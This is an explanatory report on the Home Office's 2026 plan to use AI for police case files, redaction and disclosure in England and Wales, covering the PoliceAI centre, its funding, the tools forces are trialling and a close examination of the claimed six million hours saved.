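# AI for police case files and administration in England and Wales: the 2026 reforms

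## Police case files and the January 2026 plan

A police case file is the set of statements, exhibits, summaries and lists that a police force in England and Wales sends to the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which decides on charges in more serious cases and prosecutes them in court. Officers and civilian staff still do most of the work on it by hand. In January 2026 the Home Office, the UK government department in charge of policing, published a white paper (a formal statement of policy that often precedes a law) proposing that artificial intelligence take over part of this work. The department promised a national centre for the purpose, PoliceAI, and estimated that the change would free six million police hours a year. The plan covers the 43 forces of England and Wales but not Scotland or Northern Ireland, which run their own police services.

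### One case, from arrest to trial

In an invented but ordinary case, a man punches another man outside a pub on a Friday night and breaks one of his teeth. A doorman and a friend of the injured man see it. Officers arrive with body-worn cameras running and arrest the man who threw the punch, who says he was defending himself. They take his phone because the friend mentions that the two men had been trading messages all week.

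The paperwork starts before anyone reaches the station. An officer opens a crime record and categorises the offence under the Home Office's national counting rules. Each officer writes a statement of what they saw. An officer usually questions each witness, writes down the account and has the witness read and sign it. If the doorman speaks little English, an interpreter joins them and somebody has to translate the statement. The officers also upload their video, collect the pub's CCTV and begin a list of exhibits.

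The police interview the suspect at the station and record the interview. Someone, usually the interviewing officer, then plays the recording back and writes a summary that quotes the important answers. A full transcript comes later, and only if a trial needs one. The police can ordinarily hold a suspect for 24 hours without charge, which is rarely long enough to copy a phone and read its contents. So they release the suspect on bail while a digital unit downloads the phone. The download may contain tens of thousands of messages, plus photographs and location records, and the investigating officer searches it by date, name and keyword for that week's exchange.

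The police can charge many minor offences on their own authority. A disputed assault with an injury goes to a CPS prosecutor, who asks whether the evidence gives a realistic prospect of conviction and whether a prosecution is in the public interest. To answer, the prosecutor needs:

- a summary of the case that is fair to both sides, which the investigating officer writes;
- the statements of the injured man and the two witnesses, and a record of the interview;
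- the parts of the video that matter, and photographs or medical notes of the injury;
- the suspect's previous convictions;
- lists of the other relevant material the police have gathered, where they expect a plea of not guilty.

In many forces a civilian team checks the file before it goes to the prosecutor. The prosecutor may then charge, refuse to charge, or send the file back with a list of further work, such as getting a better copy of the CCTV or a statement from the bar staff. Each time the file comes back, the officer spends more hours on it and the injured man waits longer.

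Before the file leaves the force, someone has to redact it by removing or masking personal or sensitive details that the recipient does not need. Data protection law lets the police pass on only as much personal information as the purpose requires. The papers may also reach the accused, who should not learn from them where the doorman lives. Redacting a typed statement means removing addresses, phone numbers and dates of birth. Video takes longer because the camera picks up passers-by, number plates, perhaps a child in a doorway, and also the officer's radio, over which a controller may be reading out a stranger's name and date of birth. An editor has to find each of these and blur or mute it without altering the footage that shows the injury. Because the police redact before the charging decision, they also do this work for cases that the prosecutor then decides not to charge.

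The lists of other material help the prosecution meet its duty of disclosure. In almost any investigation the police collect relevant material that the prosecution will not use, which lawyers call unused material. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecution must give the defence any of it that might reasonably undermine the prosecution case or help the accused. The duty exists because the police have the power to seize phones and gather CCTV and the accused does not, so the police may hold the item that would clear him. In this case it could be a message the injured man sent on the Thursday, threatening to come and find the accused. In December 2017 a rape trial at Croydon Crown Court collapsed after the police handed over phone messages that helped the defence, which they had held all along.

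A disclosure officer lists the unused material on a schedule. In an ordinary assault case, this is generally the constable who investigated it. The officer describes each item in enough detail for a prosecutor to judge its importance, and points out anything that may meet the legal test. Sensitive items, such as information from an informant, go on a separate schedule. The prosecutor decides what the defence receives. A description such as "Phone download, 40,000 messages" doesn't tell the prosecutor what matters, so someone has to find out what the messages contain, which is what takes so long.

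After charge, the case goes to a magistrates' court and the defence receives a short initial set of papers. If the man pleads guilty, the file needs little more. If he pleads not guilty, the police prepare it for trial by adding the remaining statements, the dates when witnesses cannot attend, a video edited for court and a transcript of the interview. An assault of this seriousness can stay with the magistrates or go to a jury in the Crown Court. In the Crown Court, the defence must set out its case in writing, and the police then review the unused material again in light of it. If the man now says the doorman hit him first, camera angles and messages that looked irrelevant earlier may matter a great deal. The duty to keep reviewing this material lasts until the trial is over.

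Mistakes in these jobs have different consequences, whether a person or software makes them. A lawyer who doubts a line in a transcript can check it against the recording. But if nobody flags a relevant message in a download of 40,000, the prosecutor has no sign that anything is missing, and the defence may never learn that the message was there.

### What the white paper proposed for paperwork

The Home Office's white paper, *From local to national* (2026), mainly proposes to restructure policing, with far fewer forces and a new National Police Service above them. The government's news story of 26 January, *White paper sets out reforms to policing*, presented the plan as the largest reform since the police were founded two centuries ago. Only a few pages of the white paper deal with paperwork, but it contains two separate proposals for reducing the burden of case files.

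One approach is to require less paperwork. The Home Office promised to examine, with the Ministry of Justice, the CPS and the Attorney General's Office, changes that could reduce the burden on the police. These covered the disclosure regime and redaction, charging, out-of-court resolutions (cautions and similar outcomes that settle a case without prosecution) and the performance measures that police and prosecutors share. The Home Office did not commit to any particular change. It said it would consider the Independent Review of Disclosure and Sir Brian Leveson's recommendations on the criminal courts, so any reform of disclosure law was to come from elsewhere.

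The Home Office was much more definite about the other answer, which is to produce the same paperwork faster. It planned to spend over £115 million in three years on developing, testing and rolling out AI tools across all 43 forces. It expected PoliceAI (which the white paper spells "Police.AI") to concentrate in its first year on disclosure, analysing CCTV footage, producing case files, recording and classifying crime, and translating and transcribing documents. That list covers nearly every desk job in the case of the assault outside the pub, from the first crime record to the last schedule of unused material. The figure of six million hours, equivalent to 3,000 full-time posts, relates to these tasks.

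If a rule change let the police send unredacted files to prosecutors before charge, a tool that halves the time needed to redact those files would save far less than it would today. The white paper contains no estimate of how either measure would affect the savings from the other.

Redaction is missing from the first-year list because the Home Office was already paying for it separately. Since 2025-26 it has subsidised software that finds and masks faces, number plates and similar details in video, and a person then checks the result. The Home Office estimated that such tools can save officers up to 60 per cent of the time they spend redacting case files, if a force uses them "as part of an efficient operational process". It put the national saving at 11,000 officer days a month. At eight hours a day, that is a little over a million hours a year, which is consistent with the "1 million hours"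 that ministers quoted in June for the same technology in all 43 forces.

A third strand, robotic process automation, is simpler software that follows fixed rules to do tasks such as combining several entries about the same person or filing a crime report. It does not learn or write anything new. *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), a government factsheet of 9 June, puts spending on it so far at £10.1 million across 27 forces. The Home Office claims in the white paper that the software can do the work of ten officers for the cost of one.

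These figures all estimate how much working time a task would no longer need. They don't measure what officers did with the time saved, although the white paper treats freed hours as putting officers "on the frontline".

By June the first-year list had changed. According to the factsheet, PoliceAI was to accelerate assistants for case files and disclosure, tools that check the accuracy of crime data, rapid analysis of CCTV and other digital media, and the identification and classification of images. It was also to explore fully what police could do with Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, and to set up safeguards for it. Copilot is generative AI, which writes new text in response to instructions and can state false things fluently. Transcription and translation, which the white paper had placed among the first-year priorities, now appeared as pilots, "for wider rollout in future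 years". That order is sensible if the tools need more testing, but it means that one part of the list behind the six million hours will arrive later than the white paper implied.

### What PoliceAI does, and what it leaves to the forces

The white paper gave PoliceAI three functions, which the factsheet describes in more detail. A force might, for example, want software to summarise interviews like the one in the assault case.

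PoliceAI's AI Lab is to test commercial and open-source products on British police material, compare them, and adjust them or write prompting guides where that improves the results. It is also to run a "sandbox", a closed environment in which police can try a model on data before using it in live investigations. An enablement team would then help forces adopt the products. The team can contribute to the cost of set-up and training, and it works with BlueLight Commercial, which handles purchasing for the police nationally, to buy for many forces at once. PoliceAI's remaining function covers strategy, oversight and coordination. It includes the public register, which lists the AI tools that police use and the checks they made before using them.

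The factsheet also sets out the limits of the centre's remit. PoliceAI will not run models for everyday police work; individual forces or other national services will continue to do that. It will build models from scratch only in exceptional cases. The Police Digital Service, a separate body, will continue to assess cyber security. The chief officer of each force, not PoliceAI, will still decide whether using a given tool is ethical and whether to use it at all.

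The planned national rollout depends on 43 separate decisions. PoliceAI can offer evidence, money and a good price, but a chief constable can still refuse or buy something else. The government expects every chief constable to complete the public register and has said it will act where one does not, but they only have to report on tools, not adopt them. The white paper's longer-term remedy for uneven adoption is the National Police Service, which would have the power to set mandatory standards for technology and data. The Home Office plans to move PoliceAI into that service once it exists.

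For now the centre is part of the College of Policing, the professional body that sets standards and training for the police. Its director answers to the College's chief executive and board, and through them to the Home Secretary, who sets the centre's yearly objectives through the terms of its grant. Alex Murray became interim director. He previously led on AI for the National Police Chiefs' Council, the chiefs' coordinating body.

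The centre began assembling its staff in April 2026 and the government launched it on 10 June. *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, that day's announcement, schedules large-scale pilots in up to ten forces during 2026-27, using tools that help officers to triage, disclose and summarise digital evidence. All forces would get the tools in 2027. If "2026-27" means the financial year, as it usually does in British government, the pilots run until the end of March 2027 and the national rollout follows within nine months. That leaves little time to correct problems found in the pilots before at least 33 more forces get the tools. An assault case that ends in a contested Crown Court trial can easily take more than nine months from arrest to verdict, so defence lawyers will not have had the chance to challenge many of the pilot files at trial before the rollout starts.

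### The money

Official statements give three different totals for the plan, and they are compatible once one knows what each includes.

| Sum over three years | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| £115 million | AI and automation as a whole: PoliceAI, video redaction tools, robotic process automation, handling of non-emergency calls, 40 live facial recognition units |
| £75 million, within the £115 million | PoliceAI |
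| £26 million, on top of the £115 million | A national facial recognition system |
| £141 million | The whole package, which the June announcement rounds to £140 million |

Facial recognition is therefore funded both inside and outside the £115 million. The white paper allots £11.6 million to live facial recognition and its national coordination, and this seems to be the part inside. Adding the £26 million system brings the total to nearly £38 million, more than a quarter of the package. The technology finds wanted people in crowds and on databases but does not help with case files.

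About £28 million of the £115 million is left for redaction tools, process automation and calls from the public after PoliceAI and live facial recognition are funded. The June announcement also includes £16.5 million to modernise how the police and the public interact, including AI that transcribes 999 and 101 calls, but it is unclear whether this is part of the £28 million. If it is, about £12 million remains for redaction and process automation over three years. The £75 million for PoliceAI also covers work other than paperwork, including a hub to deal with criminal uses of AI, such as deepfakes, and work on stolen tools and shoplifting. The £140 million is therefore the wrong figure to compare with the six million hours.

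These figures exclude the more than £50 million that the Home Office had already spent on police AI in 2024-25 and 2025-26. They also exclude what forces spend from their own core budgets, which have funded most police AI work to date, according to the factsheet.

### After the change of government

Keir Starmer's government produced the white paper. In May 2026 it announced a Police Reform Bill in the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws for the session (*The King's Speech 2026*, 2026). The Institute for Government, a think tank, described the Bill as the follow-up to the white paper and the means of creating the National Police Service. On 14 July, *Burnham sets out blueprint for power to end cover-up culture* (Harding, 2026) described Andy Burnham as the likely next Prime Minister. By mid-September he had taken office and reappointed Shabana Mahmood, who had published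 the white paper, as Home Secretary.

Mahmood told the Home Affairs Committee on 15 September that the case for police reform "remains unchanged" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Her one real adjustment was to ask Lord Hogan-Howe, the former Metropolitan Police Commissioner who was reviewing how many forces there should be, to test his findings again against the new government's aim of devolving power to mayors and local authorities by default. She reported no change of direction on the National Police Service and said that plans and the drafting of the Bill were well under way. She gave no firm date for the new service but said that a clearer timetable would follow once the Bill was before Parliament.

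Since then, opposition has focused on mergers. *Cooke's Recipe for Police Reform* (Shaw, 2026), a journalist's account from 16 November, reports that Hogan-Howe had submitted his review but the Home Office had not published it. The review was believed to recommend cutting the 43 forces to fewer than a dozen. Twenty-nine elected police and crime commissioners, whose posts the white paper would abolish, and two deputy mayors had written to Burnham asking him to stop the mergers, and people who know the Prime Minister thought he was lukewarm about them. Shaw saw no prospect yet of the legislation that mergers would need. Two days later, Mahmood gave police leaders a plan that starts at the local level, with around 200 Local Police Commands roughly matching council areas. The Home Office's *Local Police Commands created to tackle everyday crime* (2026) keeps the National Police Service as the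 top of three layers, and mentions neither PoliceAI nor a Bill.

According to the public record in early December 2026, the National Police Service remains government policy, officials are drafting the Bill that ministers have promised, and the merger plan is in some doubt. PoliceAI is less at risk than any of these. It needed no new law because the Home Office funds it through a grant under the Police Act 1996, which is the reason given in the factsheet for starting with it. The new government has not announced any change to PoliceAI's budget or timetable.

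A delay to the Bill would still affect PoliceAI. Without a National Police Service, it stays in the College of Policing and has to persuade forces one at a time, and the white paper describes those forces as having different operating systems, standards and processes. The College's leadership is also changing. Sir Andy Marsh, who welcomed PoliceAI in June as the College's chief executive, had been appointed Chief Inspector of Constabulary by November, according to Shaw. That role moves him from the body that hosts PoliceAI to the one that inspects the forces using its tools.

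On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into technology in policing. It covers how forces are adopting AI, whether new tools deliver the benefits they were bought for, and whether the white paper's centralised approach would help. The committee's *New inquiry* (2026) reports that an earlier national project to modernise the Police National Database ended unfinished because it failed to meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality. Written evidence is due by 3 February 2027, while the pilots in the first forces are still running.

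## What AI tools forces are trying

In January 2026, about a week before the white paper came out, Sir Andy Marsh of the College of Policing told The Telegraph that the College had come across some 1,400 innovative practices in police forces that year, and that "somewhere in the region of 100 of them are AI-related". Other outlets changed the meaning of that number. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* prints the full remark but introduces it with the claim that police chiefs are evaluating around 100 projects. In *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals*, McCaffrey (2026) wrote for GB News that forces were currently testing them.

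Marsh said only that the College knew of a hundred practices, not how many were in daily use, on trial or already abandoned. It is also unclear whether two forces that buy the same redaction software count as one practice or two. Many of the hundred may have nothing to do with case files. The examples in the coverage include a search tool for CCTV and doorbell footage, which two forces were testing, and a plan to use predictive software to identify the 1,000 men most dangerous to women and girls. Neither the College nor the Home Office appears to have published a list of the projects, so outsiders can't tell how many concern paperwork.

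Marsh described the College's job as testing these practices "with rigorous evaluation" and then spreading the ones that work "like wildfire through policing". But forces' successful AI projects often stay local, as Jacques (2026) reported in *New national AI centre 'will drive innovation' across forces*. A project may start when a force buys a product or writes its own, or with money from the STAR fund, which the Police Chief Scientific Adviser runs. The fund has paid for a trial of software that summarises case files, according to *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)*. Since June, PoliceAI's AI Lab has been responsible for testing AI products for all forces.

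There seems to be no public count of how many of the hundred have a published evaluation. The nearest evidence suggests that few do, at least among tools that write text. Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales*, found little evaluation of the generative tools they came across and named one exception, a witness-statement tool in Hertfordshire. They suggest this is partly because nobody has settled what a good summary of a statement looks like, so testers have no correct answer to compare the software's output with. They also point to a lack of suitable benchmarks and say that traditional methods for scoring computer-written text can't deal with invented content.

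### Seventy tools across criminal justice

Taka and colleagues wrote their interim report for PROBabLE Futures, a four-year project that Northumbria University leads with five other universities. The name refers to "probabilistic" AI, which learns from data and produces likely answers rather than certain ones. The project's main report, *The Use of Probabilistic AI in Law Enforcement* (Lawal, Kotsoglou and colleagues, 2026), came out in June 2026 and describes how professionals in policing, prosecution and the courts see and use these tools. An interactive online map accompanies it. Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026) reports that the team had identified 70 tools, of which 27 were live.

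The researchers built the map from public sources, such as the websites of forces and software companies, and from interviews between May 2025 and January 2026. By the time of the interim report they had interviewed 16 people, including nine police officers from seven forces. Some of the people they approached refused or ignored the invitation, and a couple withdrew. For at least 36 of the 43 forces, they therefore relied on published information and what other people mentioned. Taka and colleagues say that many more tools may be in use.

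The count of 70 is of tools, so a product that ten forces use counts once. It includes only software that learns from data, which leaves out robotic process automation, but it covers prisons, probation and the courts as well as the police. The 70 therefore can't be a subset of Marsh's hundred or an update of it.

The team sorts tools by what they do with information. In the pub assault case, software that transcribes the recorded interview does "analysis", because it converts or classifies existing information. Software that combines the suspect's record with other data to score his risk of reoffending does "synthesis". Software that drafts the doorman's statement or summarises the file does "generation". A tool can do more than one. The table compares the interim count with the later one, using the breakdown in *England and Wales*, an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch. The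 December numbers for stage and function come from percentages, so they may be out by one.

| | December 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All tools | 58 | 70 |
| Live | 19 | 27 |
| Trialled | 22 | 27 |
| Experimental, or stage unknown | 16 | 16 |
| Can do analysis | 37 | 41 |
| Can do synthesis | 19 | 19 |
| Can do generation | 15 | 28 |
| Share from commercial vendors | 57% | 52% |

Northumbria University gives a higher figure of around 34 tools at trial or pilot stage, probably because it also counts experimental tools. There were seven of these in December.

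Most of the change came from tools that can write new content, whose number nearly doubled, while the number of tools that predict or profile stayed the same. Some of that growth may come from better information, since the team was still interviewing people and correcting its records. But it fits interviewees' reports of strong and growing interest in large language models (the technology behind Copilot and similar assistants). Forces had tried these models on witness statements, translation, summaries, lists of interview questions and "points to prove", the elements of an offence that the prosecution must establish.

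The interim report also records the stages of a case at which each tool is used. Of the 58 tools, 43 were used in the investigation, two in the charging decision and one at trial. Taka and colleagues think this may reflect greater caution closer to the most important decisions. But prosecutors make charging decisions using papers that the police produced during the investigation, so software that drafted a statement in those papers has influenced the decision even though the report does not list it at that stage. Taka told Statewatch that a generative tool could inadvertently add something to a witness statement that makes a weak case look stronger, leading to a charge where there should have been none.

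In the main report on accountability, researchers found AI valuable for transcription, redaction and some other uses where the people responsible had designed a tool carefully for a defined problem and evaluated it well. Elsewhere, they found forces adopting AI faster than anyone was building the rules and checks for it. Everybody promises that a person will review the output, but that review often exists in name only. The researchers also warn that people may stop checking a tool once it is nearly always right, and so miss its rare mistakes.

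The risk grows when one tool's output becomes another's input. Suppose the police use software to transcribe a foreign-language recording, translate the transcript and then summarise the translation. If the software mishears a word, the translation will also be wrong, and the summary may state the error as fact. An officer who reads only the summary has no reason to doubt it. The report's 26 recommendations include further research on such chains, independent national evaluation of tools other than facial recognition, and mandatory public registers.

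In *Police use of AI*, written for the campaign group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) wrote that the map had found over 70 tools in use. Only 27 were live, and some of those belong to other parts of the justice system. Liberty was arguing for regulation, but the press made the same error in a story about police ambition, inflating Marsh's figure of a hundred by leaving out its qualifications.

For *Policing and artificial intelligence*, a report for the Police Foundation think tank, Muir and O'Connell (2025) sent a survey to the chief information officers of all 43 forces in 2024. Only nine replied, so the report uses their comments rather than calculating percentages. The uses they listed ranged from redaction to lie detection, and mixed tools that forces already had with ones they were only considering. Interviewees and respondents suggested face-blurring software for video and automated production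 of case files as ideas for the future. By 2026 the Home Office was subsidising face-blurring software, and PoliceAI had put case file assistants on its list for the first year.

### Tools for the case file

Most of the paperwork tools that forces have discussed in public take over a single job. One of the older ones is DocDefender, which Bedfordshire Police was using when Muir and O'Connell did their research. It redacts documents before the force sends them to the CPS and removes their metadata, the hidden information about who created a file and how. Officers told Muir and O'Connell that doing this by hand was "morale destroying".

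Devon & Cornwall Police and Dorset Police are at an earlier stage with a different product, Secure Redact, which removes types of personal information that the user has selected in advance. In a freedom of information reply of 31 July, Devon & Cornwall Police (2026) described a pilot across the two forces with about 100 officers and staff. Managers had not decided whether to extend it and were to review the evidence at meetings in July and September. The force held no estimate of the hours the software might save overall. Seven weeks before the reply, ministers had described audio and video redaction software as technology "we are rolling out", but these two forces were still piloting it.

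Hertfordshire's proof-of-concept tool, ADA, uses a large language model to draft witness statements. Two Open University researchers, Paul Walley and Helen Glasspoole-Bird, published an evaluation of it in March 2025. ADA reduced the work for officers who took statements. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also made work for the disclosure officer and the CPS, who had to disclose every version of a statement that officers produced with the tool. If a statement goes through three drafts, they have three documents to account for instead of one. A trial that timed only the officer taking the statement would miss the extra work.

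West Midlands Police uses BriefCam to make recorded video searchable, so investigators can look for relevant moments without watching all the footage. Statewatch reports that Cumbria Police has a contract with the same company. Someone still has to watch the clips the tool finds and decide what belongs in the file.

In January, Greater Manchester Police was testing a broader assistant. McCaffrey describes AI that gives officers at domestic violence calls immediate access to criminal law and guidance. It helps them deal with counter-allegations at the scene, prepare to interview the suspect and make the right applications to a court. In the pub case, where the suspect says he was defending himself, an officer might use something similar to check which questions the law on self-defence requires. This isn't quite paperwork, but an interview that misses a necessary question leads to a thin file,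 which a prosecutor is likely to send back.

Analysing phone data is the largest task in many investigations, and the tools for it are among the least settled. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reported in July that tools under development with Palantir, an American software company, would let investigators use AI to analyse data extracted from mobile phones. In principle, such a tool could search the 40,000 messages in the assault case for the threat that the injured man sent on the Thursday, even if he used none of the keywords an officer would think to try. A court would need to know whether the tool finds that message reliably, but a tool still in development has no record in real cases.

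Palantir's involvement is also politically difficult. The Mayor of London, Sir Sadiq Khan, blocked a proposed two-year deal for the company to automate intelligence analysis in the Metropolitan Police's criminal investigations, according to Enfield Dispatch's *Transparency 'really important' as Met Police expands use of AI* (2026). The Met is running a separate pilot with Palantir on integrity problems among its own staff. PoliceAI's digital evidence pilots, in up to ten forces, may approach the same task differently, but the government did not name the forces or the software when it announced the pilots in June.

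The probation service, by contrast, has a single in-house tool, Justice Transcribe, which records and summarises meetings. According to McClory-Tiarks and colleagues, it processed over 800,000 meetings between October 2025 and early June 2026. Official policy is for PoliceAI to reuse products from elsewhere in the public sector as much as possible, and Justice Transcribe is an obvious candidate. Transcribing a police interview under caution is more demanding than transcribing a probation meeting, though, because lawyers may argue over the exact words at trial.

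All these lists are less complete than they look because they can miss the use of general-purpose assistants. When an officer pastes a long statement into Copilot and asks for a summary, the force is using AI on a case file, but that use may not be part of any project or pilot, or appear on any map of police AI.

### The public register

The public can learn about the Secure Redact pilot because Devon & Cornwall Police answered a freedom of information request. Enfield Dispatch reported on 7 December that a London Assembly committee had heard the previous week that such requests and similar methods reveal too little about police use of AI. All 43 forces signed up in 2023 to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, the government's format for publishing this information, but Anna Cardoso of Liberty told the committee that very few use it.

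PoliceAI's register is meant to fill the gap. The centre is developing it with CENTRIC, a research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. The government promised a first version "by the autumn" (*PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*), and the National Police Chiefs' Council also expected it in autumn (*New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*). By early December there was no sign of a published version.

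According to the June factsheet, each entry should cover what the tool does, why the police use it, what risks they have identified and how they reduce them. Forces should also detail the steps they took to make sure the tool was reliable before using it on operations. The entries would add important information on risks and checks, for which the university map has no fields. The factsheet's list of contents does not include who made each tool or what stage it has reached, both of which the map records. It also omits test results, costs and the number of cases in which a force has used the tool. An entry could therefore describe a check without giving the error rate it found.

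Some details will be left out deliberately. In June, PoliceAI was still agreeing a disclosure policy with police leaders, and the Home Office expected the policy to follow the exemptions in freedom of information law. Statewatch points out that forces could then withhold information to protect investigations, national security or commercial interests. The commercial exemption could matter a good deal for case files, because companies supply more than half of the tools on the map.

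The register may also miss tools on trial. The Home Office describes it as a list of AI that forces have deployed or use in operational settings. A pilot on live cases ought to count as operational use, but a force could argue that it has not deployed a product it is still evaluating. A large share of the AI tools for paperwork are on trial, including Secure Redact.

Even a complete register would show the solicitor in the assault case only which tools the local force has, such as one for drafting witness statements. The solicitor would still depend on the disclosure officer's schedule to find out whether that tool drafted the doorman's statement and what the earlier versions contained.

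## Where the estimate of six million hours comes from

The Home Office described how it reached the figure of six million hours in footnote 76 of the white paper. Officials worked out how many hours AI pilots and deployments in police forces saved, on average, for each pound spent, then multiplied that rate by the spending the government was announcing. Most of the pilots dealt with redacting files or triaging them, which means sorting material by how closely or urgently someone needs to look at it. Officials did not count the interviews, statements and videos that forces handle in a year and estimate how much faster software would process each.

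The Home Office did not publish the rate it used or the exact sum it applied it to, but dividing the spending by six million hours gives possible rates. If officials used the whole £115 million, spread over three years, they assumed that every £6.40 would free an hour. If they used only PoliceAI's £75 million over the same period, the figure is £4.20. If they compared three years of spending with one year of savings, the £115 million comes to £19 an hour.

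The Home Office wrote in the main text that the centre's first-year work "will free up 6 million policing hours each year", but in the footnote it called the figure "a rough approximation of magnitude" and gave no range. That wording supports little more precise than a claim of "millions of hours". The footnote gives two main reasons for caution. Chief constables decide how to use the time, which affects what the public gets from the hours but not how many there are. Forces also start from different positions, so one that already has good redaction software has less to gain. The Home Office did not discuss whether a rate taken mostly from redaction and triage would hold for other kinds of work.

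The earlier caution was absent by June, when the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime* that the centre would end up "freeing up the equivalent of 3,000 extra officers".

### What six million hours amount to

If the estimate of six million hours is right, the figure of 3,000 officers is slightly too low. It works out at 2,000 hours per officer a year, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, and few officers work that much after leave and public holidays. The Home Office assumed 20 shifts of 7.5 hours a month in the white paper's next footnote, on redaction. That makes 1,800 hours a year, so six million hours would equal about 3,300 officers. The Policing Productivity Review (2023), an independent study that the then Home Secretary commissioned through the National Police Chiefs' Council, used 1,768 hours, which gives nearly 3,400.

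England and Wales had 147,430 full-time equivalent officers in March 2023, according to the Review. Divided equally among them, six million hours a year would save each officer 41 hours, or 47 minutes a week, which is 2.3 per cent of their working time. Civilian staff do much of the file work, so they should share the saving, which would then be half an hour a week per person. In practice, a detective with a dozen phone downloads to read would save far more time than a neighbourhood constable.

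### How much work goes into case files

The Policing Productivity Review provides the best public figures on the size of the burden, although most of them come from small samples. The Review asked four forces (Durham, Kent, Leicestershire and Merseyside) how long an investigator takes to prepare a straightforward file for a charging decision. The answers ranged from 4.8 to 23 hours and averaged 14. The Review's other figures imply that forces send the CPS about 180,000 such files a year, which would take about 2.5 million hours at 14 hours each.

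Complicated cases take much longer. Kent Police estimated 112 hours for a child abuse file, and the Review gives an average of 63 hours across all types of crime. If that average held nationally, the total would exceed 11 million hours. Six million hours is either more than twice the time officers spend on these files or a little over half of it, depending on the average used.

The table shows the Review's main national estimates. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together.

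| Work on files before charge | Hours a year | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Redacting text | 770,000 | 129 pages a file, two minutes a page |
| Filling in the Investigation Management Document | 540,000 | Three hours a file |
| Building files that led to no charge | 532,000 | About 38,000 files, 14 hours each |
| Redacting files that led to no charge | 210,000 | 38,274 files, 5.5 hours each |

The 532,000 hours are now treated as the standard measure of wasted police effort. In July 2026 the UK government's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms* cited them to support using more technology. They probably underestimate the time spent, because the calculation applies the average for simple files to every case the CPS declined to charge. But not all of that time was wasted. A prosecutor can't responsibly refuse to charge the man in the pub assault without reading some kind of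 file, and deciding that the evidence is too weak is a proper result of the work.

The estimate of 210,000 hours for redaction is less reliable. In the four-force sample, redaction took about a fifth of the 14 hours, or just under three hours a file. The Review based its national figure on 5.5 hours a file, a separate estimate calculated from the number of pages and minutes of footage in a set of 2023 files. Using the lower number reduces the redaction estimate to about 107,000 hours. *Police productivity* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, which independently audits government spending for Parliament, includes the 210,000 hours in the 532,000 without mentioning the discrepancy.

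### The estimate for video redaction

The Home Office has published more of its working for audio and video redaction than for any other part of the plan. The figures come from a review it commissioned from the Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a government unit that brings in outside companies to work on public safety problems. ACE's *Creating a 60% efficiency boost for policing* describes how the team worked with 16 forces, interviewing staff, following the redaction process from start to finish and timing it. With BlueLight Commercial, the team also held demonstrations of six products already on the market and reviewed each one's speed and accuracy.

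Officers took an average of nine hours to redact about an hour of footage. A 60 per cent saving cuts that to 3.6 hours. At 7.5 hours a day, the national saving of 11,000 officer days a month comes to 990,000 hours a year.

The 60 per cent is the maximum time saved by better tools and a better-organised process together. According to footnote 77, the analysts timed current practice in several forces and compared it with redacting the same footage using both improvements. Nobody has published how much each contributed. ACE also concluded that forces needed clearer and more consistent rules on what to redact in a given case, which would save time with or without software. Its team found a trade-off between speed and accuracy, so the fastest product may leave more for a person to correct. It is unclear whether the remaining 3.6 hours include a full check of the result.

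A bigger doubt is that the two official reviews imply different redaction times per file. If 990,000 hours is 60 per cent of the total, officers now spend 1.65 million hours a year redacting audio and video. Across 180,000 files, that is more than nine hours a file for recordings alone. The Policing Productivity Review put all redaction, including text, at 5.5 hours a file by one method and under three by the other.

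ACE and the Review agree fairly well on the amount of footage. ACE's figures imply about an hour for each file, and the Review found 49 minutes of recordings in the unused material. They disagree on how long each hour of footage takes to process. The Review used a rule of thumb from Thames Valley Police, which allows one and a half times the length of the recording, a sixth of ACE's figure. Both could be right about different footage, since an hour of an empty car park may contain nothing to mask, while a crowded pub has dozens of faces moving in and out of shot. But a national estimate needs the average. If the Thames Valley rule is closer to it, a 60 per cent saving on the Review's 49 minutes a file comes to around 130,000 hours a year instead of 990,000.

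However, the 990,000 hours may leave out some savings, because the analysts counted only investigations in which the police sent a file to the CPS. Software could also save time on recordings that officers redact for cases the police later drop.

The costs suggest where the six million may have come from. The National Audit Office reports that the Home Office set aside £4.5 million in 2025-26 to help up to 27 forces with this technology. If those forces are of average size, their share of the 990,000 hours is about 620,000, which works out at a little over £7 an hour. At that rate, £38 million a year would yield 5.3 million hours. Since the footnote relies mainly on redaction and triage, the six million may be little more than the expected return on redaction software, scaled up to the whole budget.

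It isn't clear whether the six million hours include the million from redaction. The white paper attributes the six million to PoliceAI's first-year tasks and says the government is working on redaction "in addition to Police.AI", which suggests a total of seven million. But the footnote applies the rate to "the level of spending announced", and the £115 million announced includes redaction. In June the government promised "millions of hours" from PoliceAI's pilots and said that these build on the redaction work, which doesn't settle the question. If the six million include redaction, the other tools have to save five million hours.

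### From pilots to 43 forces

Redaction can account for less than half of the six million hours. Officers spend 1.65 million hours redacting recordings, on ACE's high figure, and another 770,000 redacting text, according to the Review. Eliminating both tasks would free about 2.4 million hours, so at least 3.6 million must come from other work, such as disclosure, CCTV analysis and crime recording.

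The rate may not apply to those tasks. Redaction suits software unusually well because it is repetitive and a person can see on the screen whether a face is blurred. Searching 40,000 messages for one that helps the defence takes more judgement, and checking that the software missed nothing could take nearly as long as the original search.

Multiplying by the budget also assumes that every pound saves the same amount of time. If officials applied the rate to the full £115 million, they counted paperwork savings from money spent on facial recognition vans. Early spending on a technology tends to go where it helps most. Later spending has to reach forces with older computer systems or less interest in changing how they work.

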